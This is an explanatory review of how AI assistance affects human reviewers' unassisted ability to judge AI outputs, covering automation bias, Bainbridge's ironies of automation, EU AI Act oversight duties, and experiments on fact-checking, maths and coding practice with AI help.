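# Training human reviewers of AI outputs, and what assistance does to their unassisted competence

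## What do reviewers of AI outputs do, and why does it matter what they can do alone?

A reviewer of AI outputs is a person who decides whether something an AI system has produced is correct and fit for use. Programmers do this when they read AI-written code before it goes live, doctors when they look at a spot that an image system has marked as suspicious, and editors when they check the claims in a generated article. Many reviewers now have a second AI tool to help them judge. Unassisted competence is how well a reviewer judges new cases without that tool. A tool that helps reviewers today also takes over some of the work through which they learn and keep their skill, so they may lack the unassisted competence that organisations tend to assume will be there when they need it.

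*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) starts with a hypothetical organisation that uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Staff review the changes, but an automated analysis tool does much of the detailed checking, and does it well. Reviews get faster, reviewers less often have to work out a fault from scratch, and keeping all of them in practice seems less urgent. Then the tool goes down. The service still needs changes, and code compiles even if it hasn't been scanned, so nothing forces the team to stop. Under a written policy, experienced staff will review the changes instead. But neither the team's good record while the tool was running nor the number of reviewers on the rota shows that they can still do this.

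### The system under review and the assistant

The software team uses two kinds of AI. The system under review helps write the code, and the analysis tool is the assistant that helps the reviewer judge it. More faults reach the reviewer if the code-writing system gets worse, whereas if only the assistant gets worse, the number of faults stays the same but the assistant flags fewer of them.

In some jobs, the same AI system both assists the reviewer and produces the output under review. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, a polyp detector highlights patches of the live image that may be growths. The highlight helps the doctor find polyps, but it is also an AI output that the doctor has to accept or reject. Switching the detector off removes both the help and the output to review, so "unassisted" means finding polyps by eye. Budzyń and colleagues measured this in their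 2025 colonoscopy study, which Gan and Gan treat as the closest existing observation of the problem.

Much of the research on automation and skill concerns people who carry out tasks, so it may not apply directly to reviewers, who judge the results. Gan and Gan distinguish execution (producing a first-pass output) from evaluation (judging whether the output is correct and fit for use), and it isn't obvious that the two abilities grow or fade at the same rate.

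### Five reasons for missing the same error

Suppose an AI-written code change leaves out a permission check, so any customer can open any other customer's records, and the reviewer approves it. That approval could have at least five different explanations.

The reviewer may once have been good at spotting missing permission checks but lost the skill after two years in which the tool caught them all. This is deskilling, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, defines as regression through disuse. A junior colleague who joined after the tool arrived may never have developed the skill. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a competency that should have formed during training.

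Tsim and colleagues use "mis-skilling" for any flawed competency that looks like genuine learning. For reviewers, a narrower sense is more useful, in which they have learned the assistant's errors as if they were correct. If the tool has been passing an unsafe pattern for months, for example, a reviewer who keeps seeing it pass may come to think it is safe. That reviewer will be confident and will go on making the mistake after the tool is gone.

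With automation bias, by contrast, the reviewer's skill can be intact. The reviewer would have found the hole by looking, but didn't look because the tool showed no warning. The term describes behaviour while an aid is in use, and covers both following its wrong advice and missing what it fails to flag. Experts are subject to it too, according to the research Gan and Gan summarise.

Finally, a skilled and sceptical reviewer may have lost track of what has changed. For example, a reviewer who has only skimmed the last thirty changes may not know that someone moved the permission check out of another module yesterday. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated plants, Bainbridge (1983) described this awareness as the operator's "working storage", a running picture of the process made up of predictions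 and decisions already worked out. The picture takes time to build, so operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

These problems need very different remedies. Someone who has lost track needs an hour with the change history, while someone who was never trained needs months of training. A deferential expert may need neither, only a different way of seeing the tool's verdict. An organisation that mistakes one problem for another will spend money on the wrong remedy.

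### Why a score obtained with help cannot tell them apart

All five reviewers have the same record of one missed error. With a good enough tool, they could also all have excellent records. Tsim and colleagues cite a similar case from hospital training, in which a second-year resident hands in an AI-generated note that is flawless in structure and detail, then struggles to explain the reasoning behind it.

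A little arithmetic shows how much an assisted score can hide. The usual measure of how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones is the sensitivity index, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the person catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they wrongly reject, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. In the model that Gan and Gan use, the person and the tool contribute independent evidence, and then the squares add:

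assisted d′² = unassisted d′² + the tool's own d′²

One organisation in the simulation catches 91.1 percent of errors with its checker running, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. These rates give a d′ of 2.993, whose square is 8.96. The checker contributes 6.25 of this and the reviewers 2.71, which is enough for them to catch 50 percent of errors without the checker. If a weaker checker contributed 2.25 and better reviewers 6.71, the assisted score would still be 91.1 percent, but by the same formula the reviewers would catch about 83 percent of errors alone.

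So the assisted figure is the sum of what the tool contributes and what the reviewer knows, and nobody can work out either part from the total alone. The formula also assumes that reviewers make full use of both. Real reviewers who defer to the tool don't make full use of their own knowledge, so the total also includes an unknown amount of automation bias.

Switching the assistant off removes its contribution and the reviewer's chance to defer to it. But a low unassisted score is equally consistent with deskilling and never-skilling, and only an earlier score from the same person can distinguish them. Detecting mis-skilling requires checking which errors the reviewer makes and whether they match the assistant's.

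### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that automation erodes the skills of the people meant to back it up is over forty years old. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall the less often people use it. Operators develop a working knowledge of how a plant behaves only through practice, with feedback about what worked, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become inexperienced, yet will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

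Bainbridge also foresaw a problem with the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run such plants by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Her argument covers both deskilling and never-skilling, though the second term was not applied to AI until much later.

Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plant managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator has to check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated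 systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's point about manual control applies poorly to people reviewing code or factual claims, because it concerns fine timing and a code reviewer can usually take an hour over a change. The point about knowledge applies better, since diagnosing a fault in a program also draws on experience of how programs go wrong. Reviewers have one advantage over plant monitors, who rarely touched the controls, in that a reviewer with an assistant still looks at outputs every day. Whether reading an output beside the assistant's verdict counts as practice is an empirical question. Bainbridge's paper could not have settled it, because it drew on other researchers' studies of operators and reported no experiment of its own.

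In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when a person approves the work of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Some of the work they cite describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. These shortcuts are closer to automation bias than to lost skill, and the developers might review the work well if someone made them check it.

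Gan and Gan add an economic reason. The better a working checker is, the fewer errors each extra unit of human skill prevents, so a manager who weighs costs sensibly will pay for less skill. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker runs and 21.5 percent when it first fails. The organisation with the worst checker catches 86.8 percent and 75.0 percent. These figures depend on chosen parameters, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. The gap also closes to 6 points after ten periods because retraining begins at once. The result can reverse where a tool makes expert interpretation more valuable, as some tools do. Still, the simulation shows that a series of reasonable decisions could leave an organisation with a very weak fallback.

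### When reviewers have only their own judgement

An outage is the simplest case. The assistant is gone, everybody knows it, and the team can at least choose to slow down.

In a silent failure, the assistant keeps running but no longer performs well, perhaps because the work has drifted away from what its makers validated it on. Reviewers then need unassisted competence, and they need to use it even though no warning appears, so a highly skilled reviewer with a strong automation bias offers no protection.

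Reviewers also need unaided competence for unfamiliar cases. A new programming framework or a rare disease may lie outside the assistant's coverage, and it will often be new to the reviewer too. Gan and Gan conclude that tests of unaided detection should use the kind of case reviewers would face during an interruption, since a good score on routine work does little to predict performance on such cases. Bainbridge had already pointed out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies.

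The assistant also shares some errors with the system under review. If both rely on the same out-of-date reference, or if the same model writes and checks an answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Only a person with an independent way to check the answer will catch the mistake. A reviewer who consults the same faulty reference lacks one, even when working without the assistant.

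A reserve of human skill isn't always the best protection in these situations. An organisation may be able to postpone the decision, suspend the service, or use a second checking tool that fails for different reasons. It can also temporarily accept more false alarms. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, the organisation with the best checker raises its detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 percent just by letting false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent. But most of these measures work only if somebody notices that the assistant has failed, so those measures don't help with silent failures or shared errors.

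### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and splits that duty between two parties. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the design rule, which falls mainly on the provider that develops the system. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its capacities and limits, interpreting its output correctly, deciding to disregard or reverse that output, and stopping the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

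Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, the deployer, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. The deployer can decide how to organise its own resources to do this.

To decide to reverse an output, an overseer needs a judgement that doesn't come from the output. Yet, as Gan and Gan note, the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would be competent while an automated component is unavailable. Aviation and nuclear regulators do set minimum amounts of recent practice. A deployer could presumably satisfy the wording of Article 26 with someone who was competent when appointed.

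The 2026 amendments kept the competence requirement in Article 26 but loosened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to the new text quoted on the *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, give the burden on smaller firms as the reason for the change.

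Neither oversight article applies yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and their previous deadline was 2 August 2026. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A hospital's polyp detector would belong to this later group if it counts as high-risk. An AI system that writes code for an ordinary web service probably belongs to neither group, so of the duties described here, only the literacy duty would apply to the team reviewing its code.

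## Does checking claims with AI help make people better or worse at checking them alone?

Fact-checking is one of the easier kinds of review to test, because researchers can compare people's verdicts with those professional fact-checkers have already reached on thousands of claims. In three studies from 2026, people checked claims or news items with an AI assistant and later judged new ones without it. They were far more accurate while they had the assistant, but none of the research teams found a lasting improvement once it was gone. It is less clear whether the help made people worse, because only one study included a group that did no checking, and the only reported comparison with people who searched for themselves has serious flaws.

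### Why a falling score need not mean lost skill

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's accuracy fell sharply as soon as they lost the AI assistant. After practising on health claims with the assistant, participants judged eight more, the first four with it and the last four without it. Accuracy dropped from 88.6 to 69.2 percent among those who saw the assistant's verdict before giving their own, and from 92.1 to 64.3 percent among those who had to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict.

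The falls of 19 and 28 points could have happened without any loss of skill. Suppose someone can judge 65 percent of health claims correctly alone. With an assistant that is always right, as Trattner's was, they might reach 90 percent, then return to 65 when the assistant is removed. Their score would drop by 25 points even though their skill hadn't changed. A more accurate assistant would tend to produce a bigger drop in the same person.

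A loss of skill would show up in a comparison with people's earlier unassisted scores on equally hard claims, or with the scores of similar people who never had the assistant. Trattner's eight claims allow neither comparison. They also don't give a clean estimate of what the assistant added, because the help always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the last four answers. Trattner acknowledges this and proposes measuring a tool's effect on performance during use separately from the effect of earlier use on later performance.

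### Ten days later, on new claims

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) did have a comparison group. The researchers built a fact-checking assistant, also called Althea, and enrolled 961 adults in the United States. Participants judged whether real claims about politics, health and celebrities were supported, refuted, or did not have enough evidence. One true claim was that the language app Duolingo apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson.

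The Summary group saw Althea's verdict and its sources. The Exploratory group used Althea to investigate each claim step by step, choosing whether to look at the source, existing fact-checks, other evidence or opposing arguments, and giving their own view along the way. The self-search group got the claim and a page of instructions, and checked it however they liked. A control group read unrelated news. About ten days later, everyone who came back judged five new claims without Althea.

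| Group | Enrolled | Correct in first session | Correct on new claims ten days later | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 218 | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Exploratory | 203 | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Unrelated news (control) | 219 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Self-search | 321 | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |

In the first session, both AI groups were about 25 points more accurate than the control group. The AI helped most with the claims people found hardest. Only 38 percent of participants judged the Duolingo claim correctly at the start, but more than 90 percent of each AI group did so after using Althea. Ten days later, the AI groups were no more accurate than the control group on new claims.

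Even the effect of the corrections had mostly faded. On five claims repeated from the first session, the Summary group fell from 85.2 to 57.5 percent and the Exploratory group from 84.1 to 58.3. But the control group, which never used Althea, also fell on its repeated claims, from 58.2 to 49.3 percent, so a decline of about nine points can occur without AI use. Repetition may be one cause, since false claims tend to seem truer the more often people see them. Churina and colleagues included new claims partly for this reason.

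On the new claims, the AI groups did no better than the control group. The control group had done no fact-checking exercise, so its 61.4 percent is roughly what people could manage without one, and a session with Althea taught the AI groups nothing measurable. The result also doesn't show that Althea damaged their judgement, because neither AI group scored below the control group by more than chance could explain.

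The study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, though. The reported means and test statistics imply a margin of error of about eight points on each comparison. The true effect could be between a loss of about eight points and a gain of about seven for the Summary group, and between a loss of about ten and a gain of about five for the Exploratory group.

More surprisingly, people learned little from the Exploratory version, which was designed to take them through a method they could reuse. Its users tried an average of four of the five kinds of checking, compared with about three in the Summary group, and Churina and colleagues report that they were still using a wider range at the follow-up. But among users of Althea, those who had tried a wider range in the first session were no more accurate ten days later. Going through the steps with an assistant apparently didn't give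 people the judgement the steps require.

The Exploratory version also supplied more answers than its description suggests. In the sample conversation that Churina and colleagues print, Althea gives a provisional decision after the first step and then shows a professional fact-checker's rating of "True". This version's failure to teach therefore doesn't show that an assistant supplying evidence without a verdict would also fail, because the experiment didn't test one.

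### The people who searched for themselves

A reviewer who doesn't check claims with an assistant would realistically check them without one, so the self-search group is a more relevant comparison than the people who read unrelated news. The self-search group scored 16 points higher than the control group on the new claims and 18 points higher than the Exploratory group. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that only unaided practice really helped. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence for it.

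One reason is that the self-search condition was added later. Churina and colleagues randomly assigned 640 people to the other three conditions, then recruited 321 more for this one. The new recruits resembled the earlier participants in age, gender, education and party, but without random assignment they may still have differed in how well they could judge claims. The materials may also have differed. The paper describes them as the same for everyone, but the sample claim shown with the self-search instructions, a September 2025 headline about drug arrests, isn't among the ten claims listed for the other groups.

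Fewer than half of the self-search group (147 of 321 people) came back. Those who returned had averaged 75.8 percent in the first session, compared with 71.0 percent for those who didn't, though that gap could be due to chance. To test how much dropout might matter, Churina and colleagues removed roughly the top-scoring third of the returners, on the assumption that the lower return rate had excluded only weak performers. The average then fell to between 63 and 67 percent, which was still higher than in the other groups, but not by a statistically significant margin. The advantage would disappear entirely only if the people who stayed away would have averaged 43 to 48 percent, well below the control group's average. Dropout could therefore explain much of the advantage, but probably not all of it.

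It is also unclear how the self-search group checked their claims, because the researchers kept no record of the sources they consulted. Some of them probably used chatbots. The instructions allowed "any websites, tools, or strategies you would normally use", and when eight people checked a claim with ordinary web tools in interviews for the same project, chatbot queries were increasingly part of their process. The condition therefore represents self-directed search, possibly with AI, and can't be treated as practice without AI.

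The follow-up test also had only five claims, so a 16-point advantage means the average person got about 0.8 more claims right. If many people in the later group had happened to read about one of the five in the news, that alone could account for a good part of the difference.

The self-search group didn't improve. Members who returned for the follow-up scored 75.8 percent in the first session and 77.1 percent in the second, a difference well within chance. Churina and colleagues report that the group gained 10.2 points relative to the control group's change over the same period, but they used new claims for the self-search group and repeated claims for the control group. On new claims, the control group, which had read unrelated news, scored about three points above its first-session result, so by that comparison the self-search group gained no more than the control group.

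A flat score could still hide some learning, because people could search in the first session but had to judge without tools in the second. If they judged the new claims unaided and scored as well as before, they had learned enough to make up for losing the search engine. That would be a lot to learn from one session, especially since the researchers never told them which answers were right and the median session across the study lasted 14 minutes. It seems at least as likely that the group was better to begin with, or that some members kept searching out of habit, which an online survey can't easily prevent. The 77 percent figure is a good reason to repeat the comparison with proper random assignment, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether unaided practice builds skill.

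### Four weeks of repeated help

A single session may be too short to build a skill or weaken one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for a month, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Participants judged news headlines with images, half of them real and half AI-generated. In each session, they judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued against wrong answers and supported right ones. They then judged those items again, followed by new ones alone. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks, leaving 67.

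The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. This gain partly measures persuasion, since people gave their second verdict on items whose answers they had just discussed. When someone started out wrong, the chatbot changed their mind 81 percent of the time.

Each session also produced unassisted scores from before and after the conversation. Rani and colleagues base their main warning, that AI "may ultimately degrade" people's ability to detect misinformation, on the later score. By week 4, accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in week 0. But participants took this test within minutes of relying on the chatbot, so tiredness or a habit of waiting for the answer could have lowered their scores. Rani and colleagues mention both fatigue and short-term dependency.

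The score from before the conversation is a better test of lasting skill, because by weeks 2 and 4 participants had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. Compared with the start, that score was slightly higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. The 95 percent interval for the week 4 difference runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the decline may be noise. There is no sign that people had learned to detect fakes, despite two earlier sessions of help.

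The decline straight after using the chatbot came almost entirely from the AI-generated items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed, whereas it would have risen if people had just become readier to call everything real. The hit rate (fakes identified as fake) fell while the false-alarm rate (real items called fake) stayed about the same, which means a lower sensitivity index d′. People had therefore become worse at telling fakes from real news, at least for those few minutes. This would matter to a reviewer whose assistant fails halfway through a shift, even if the effect were gone by the next morning.

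It is unclear what caused the decline, because Rani and colleagues had no group that judged items for a month without the chatbot. Trattner (2026) also notes this gap in *Verification Learning Theory*, a model of how checking leads to learning. People may have been bored by the third session. The researchers also had only 49 items to spread across the three sessions, and a harder set in week 4 would lower scores even if ability hadn't changed. Unassisted scores can fall without any AI involved, as they did by nine points in Althea's control group.

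Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as sceptics who came to trust the chatbot over the month. One of them complained in week 0 that it cited no sources and hadn't taught them anything, then in week 4 credited it with teaching them to cross-check stories. The whole group's unassisted scores did not improve. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether a tool has made them better at their job could easily get the wrong answer.

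The style of the conversation may have mattered. People tended to detect more fakes alone afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, with a correlation of 0.29. But Rani and colleagues classified conversations on 21 such features, and this correlation only just reached statistical significance, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Looking at the evidence before the verdict

If people fail to learn because the assistant gives them the answer, an obvious remedy is to have them judge the evidence before seeing that answer. Trattner reports a direct test in which 552 U.S. adults practised on ten health claims in one of three randomly assigned conditions. The answer-first group saw the AI's verdict before making their own judgement, the evidence-first group saw it afterwards, and the source-practice group practised with sources instead of the AI. After a median of eight days,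 474 of them returned and judged sixteen new claims, using cards that set out the evidence but gave no AI answer.

Evidence-first practice showed no detectable advantage over answer-first practice (odds ratio 0.79, 95 percent interval 0.62 to 1.002). If the ratio is, as usual, the odds of a correct answer after evidence-first practice divided by the odds after answer-first, the estimate favours answer-first. Unassisted scores right after practice were also higher for answer-first, at 69.2 percent compared with 64.3 percent for evidence-first.

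Trattner also tested whether the two methods were within five percentage points of each other, but the result was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show that they are equally good. Besides the order of evidence and verdict, the methods differed in whether people had to commit to a judgement first, what chance they had to revise it, and how they received feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Still, the results should discourage anyone who expected a large benefit from showing the evidence first.

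The source-practice group could settle what the self-search group leaves open, because its participants were randomly assigned to practise without AI. However, Trattner's paper compares only the two AI conditions and leaves the fuller analysis to a separate manuscript. Without the source-practice results, we can't tell whether either form of AI help was better or worse than none. The experiment also can't show whether people ended up better or worse than they started, because it had no group that skipped practice and used a fixed set of claims at each stage.

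The evidence cards also limit what the follow-up measured. People given the relevant evidence need to weigh it, but they don't need to find it or notice that something is missing. An editor checking an AI-written article usually has to do all three. A reviewer could do well on Trattner's test and still be poor at searching for evidence.

### How far this applies to reviewers

The studies suggest that an accurate assistant makes people much better at checking claims while they have it, but that a few sessions with one do little to improve their judgement afterwards. They don't establish that using an assistant leaves people worse at checking claims alone than they were before. The clearest decline, in Rani and colleagues' study, appeared straight after people had used the chatbot, but the study had no comparison group, so the cause is uncertain. It is also unclear whether people would have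 learned more by checking alone, because the evidence for that rests on the self-search group.

All three studies recruited members of the public, few of whom are likely to check claims for a living. The results are therefore better evidence about never-skilling (failing to develop a skill) than about deskilling (losing one). Newsrooms and software companies that expect junior staff to learn reviewing just by working with an assistant should take the results as a warning, and test those staff without it. The studies are a poor guide to how an assistant would affect experienced fact-checkers, who have far more skill to lose and may be better able to keep it.

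The assistants were also unusually reliable. Rani and colleagues removed the six news items that their chatbot had got wrong, and Trattner's assistant displayed fixed, correct answers. Althea reached the right verdict on all ten claims that Churina and colleagues used to compare it with other tools. Participants could therefore do very well just by agreeing with the assistant, and had little or no chance to catch it in a mistake. Reviewers are needed because AI outputs are sometimes wrong, but these studies did not test whether regular contact with an assistant's errors would make people check more carefully and learn more, or would teach them some of those errors.

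## Do people who learn a skill with AI help end up less able to work without it?

Experiments in mathematics, programming and reading have reported results for people randomly assigned to practise alone, but none of the claim-checking experiments have. In several of these, people who had practised with an AI that would give them the answer did worse on unassisted tests than people who had practised without it. Others found no difference, and in one, help written by ChatGPT improved learning. The losses vary a lot in size, and almost all the randomised evidence for them comes from tests taken within minutes of using the AI.

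A low score on such a test can mean that people learned less while they practised, or that they learned as much but didn't try very hard on the test. An employer would want to know which, because renewed effort would fix only the second problem. "Less able" also needs a comparison, since a beginner who practises with AI can improve and still fall behind one who practises alone. Most of these studies measure this kind of loss, called never-skilling.

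### A chatbot in the maths lesson

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which ran at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. The "GPT Base" classes also had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window. The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same window, but with a hidden prompt containing the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

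In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the control classes averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. GPT Base raised the practice score to about 42 but lowered the exam score to about 27, a 17 percent drop. GPT Tutor raised the practice score to about 65 and left the exam score at 32. The standard errors imply a range of 1 to 10 points for the exam loss with GPT Base, and a range from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain with GPT Tutor.

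The exam counted towards the students' grades, so they had a reason to try, and each exam problem closely matched one from the practice period. The scores therefore mostly reflect whether students had learned the methods during practice. But the researchers don't report a separate measure of effort in the exam, so part of the loss could come from students who had made little effort in practice and were slow to start trying in the exam.

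Another possible cause is mis-skilling, in which students learn the chatbot's mistakes. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered it correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers tested it. Bastani and colleagues think wrong answers were not the main problem. On problems where the chatbot often made logic errors, its users' practice scores dropped steeply, but their loss on the matching exam problem was hardly any bigger. The researchers conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and so never engaged with the material. But wrong answers may still explain some of the harm, because their regression implies an exam loss of about 5.5 points at the chatbot's average error rate and 3.5 points with no errors, and the smaller loss can't be distinguished from chance.

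It is also hard to say which feature of GPT Tutor prevented the loss, because it was both given the correct solutions and instructed to withhold them. Its students did more than twice as well as the control classes in practice but no better in the exam, although they believed they had done better. The GPT Base students didn't notice that they had done worse.

### Finding faults in unfamiliar code

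The test in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is closer to reviewing than a school maths exam is, because people had to read code and work out what was wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of them had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering concepts, code reading and debugging.

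The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. A chart in the same summary shows about 65 percent for the hand-coding group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Both this team and Bastani's report a drop of 17 percent, but the developers' drop was much larger than the Turkish students'. The students scored 17 percent below their control group, which is about 5 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The developers scored 17 points below theirs, which is a quarter of the control score, or nearly three quarters of a standard deviation. The developer study had only 52 people, so its estimate is rough. By the usual formula, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard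 deviations.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill a code reviewer most obviously needs. Anthropic explains this by saying that the people without AI ran into more errors, including misunderstandings of Trio that the quiz later tested, and had to sort them out themselves. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the quiz measured learning, and the researchers didn't separately check how hard people tried. They warned everyone that a quiz was coming but also told them to work as fast as they could, which would encourage people to let the assistant write the code. Trainees might use it differently if they had time to spare, but probably not if they had a deadline.

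Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by handing over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
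| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69 percent, which matched the developers who had no AI. The 86 percent figure comes from only two people. The gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant, and a strong programmer may be more likely to ask one question about a concept and do the rest alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 paper on AI and practice habits, likewise treats the average effect of AI access as causal but the contrast between styles of use as only descriptive.

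The four developers in the third row used the assistant to check code and find its faults, much as an assisted reviewer does. They were the slowest group and learned the least, but they may have kept asking for help because they were already struggling.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with U.S. adults recruited online. Participants had a skip button, which let the researchers measure effort as well as ability. In two experiments people practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, and in the other they answered five reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a test used in American college admissions. The control group worked alone, while the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and its solution,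 so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI, and everyone did three more problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

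Every difference is statistically significant except the skip rate in the pretest experiment.

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could meet that minimum by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the study compared a screened group with a nearly unscreened one. Liu and colleagues point out this problem and fixed it in their next experiment by screening everyone on a pretest taken without help. The gap in that experiment was 6 points, or less than a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test.

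Skipped problems account for somewhere between a third and a half of the gaps between the AI and control groups, and wrong answers account for the rest. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 83 percent in the first fractions experiment, 79 and 83 percent in the fractions experiment with a pretest, and 83 and 90 percent in the reading experiment. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability. This seems too strong, because someone who can't multiply fractions has a good reason to skip, so at least some of the skipping could be a failure to learn.

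Participants also had little reason to keep trying. They received a flat payment, and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. After ten minutes of being given answers, clicking "skip" was reasonable. A reviewer who approves outputs without checking them risks more. But the Turkish students had grades at stake and also did worse, so the lack of any reward for accuracy can't fully explain why AI practice lowers later scores.

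In the pretest experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it. The 189 people who said they mainly wanted answers later solved 65 percent of the test problems on their own, while the 82 who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The answer-seekers also skipped 13 percent of the problems, compared with 5 percent for those who wanted hints or clarifications. The two groups had performed similarly on the pretest, so this contrast is more persuasive than the one among the Trio developers.

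But the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, who hadn't used it either. The AI can't explain that gap, so these 37 were presumably more able or more determined from the start, in a way that three easy pretest problems didn't pick up. The people who asked for hints may have differed from the answer-seekers in the same way. The split between those two groups is therefore weak evidence about what hints do, though it is a good reason to run an experiment that assigns people to hints or answers.

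### When help did no harm

Other experiments found no loss on average. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 U.S. graduates puzzles that involved putting six objects in the only order that fit a set of clues. People worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI helper, then alone again. Those with the helper could ask it once per puzzle to reveal the correct positions of three objects, or of only one, depending on their group. Each request lowered the score by a fifth of a point if the person went on to solve the puzzle, and good performance earned a bonus.

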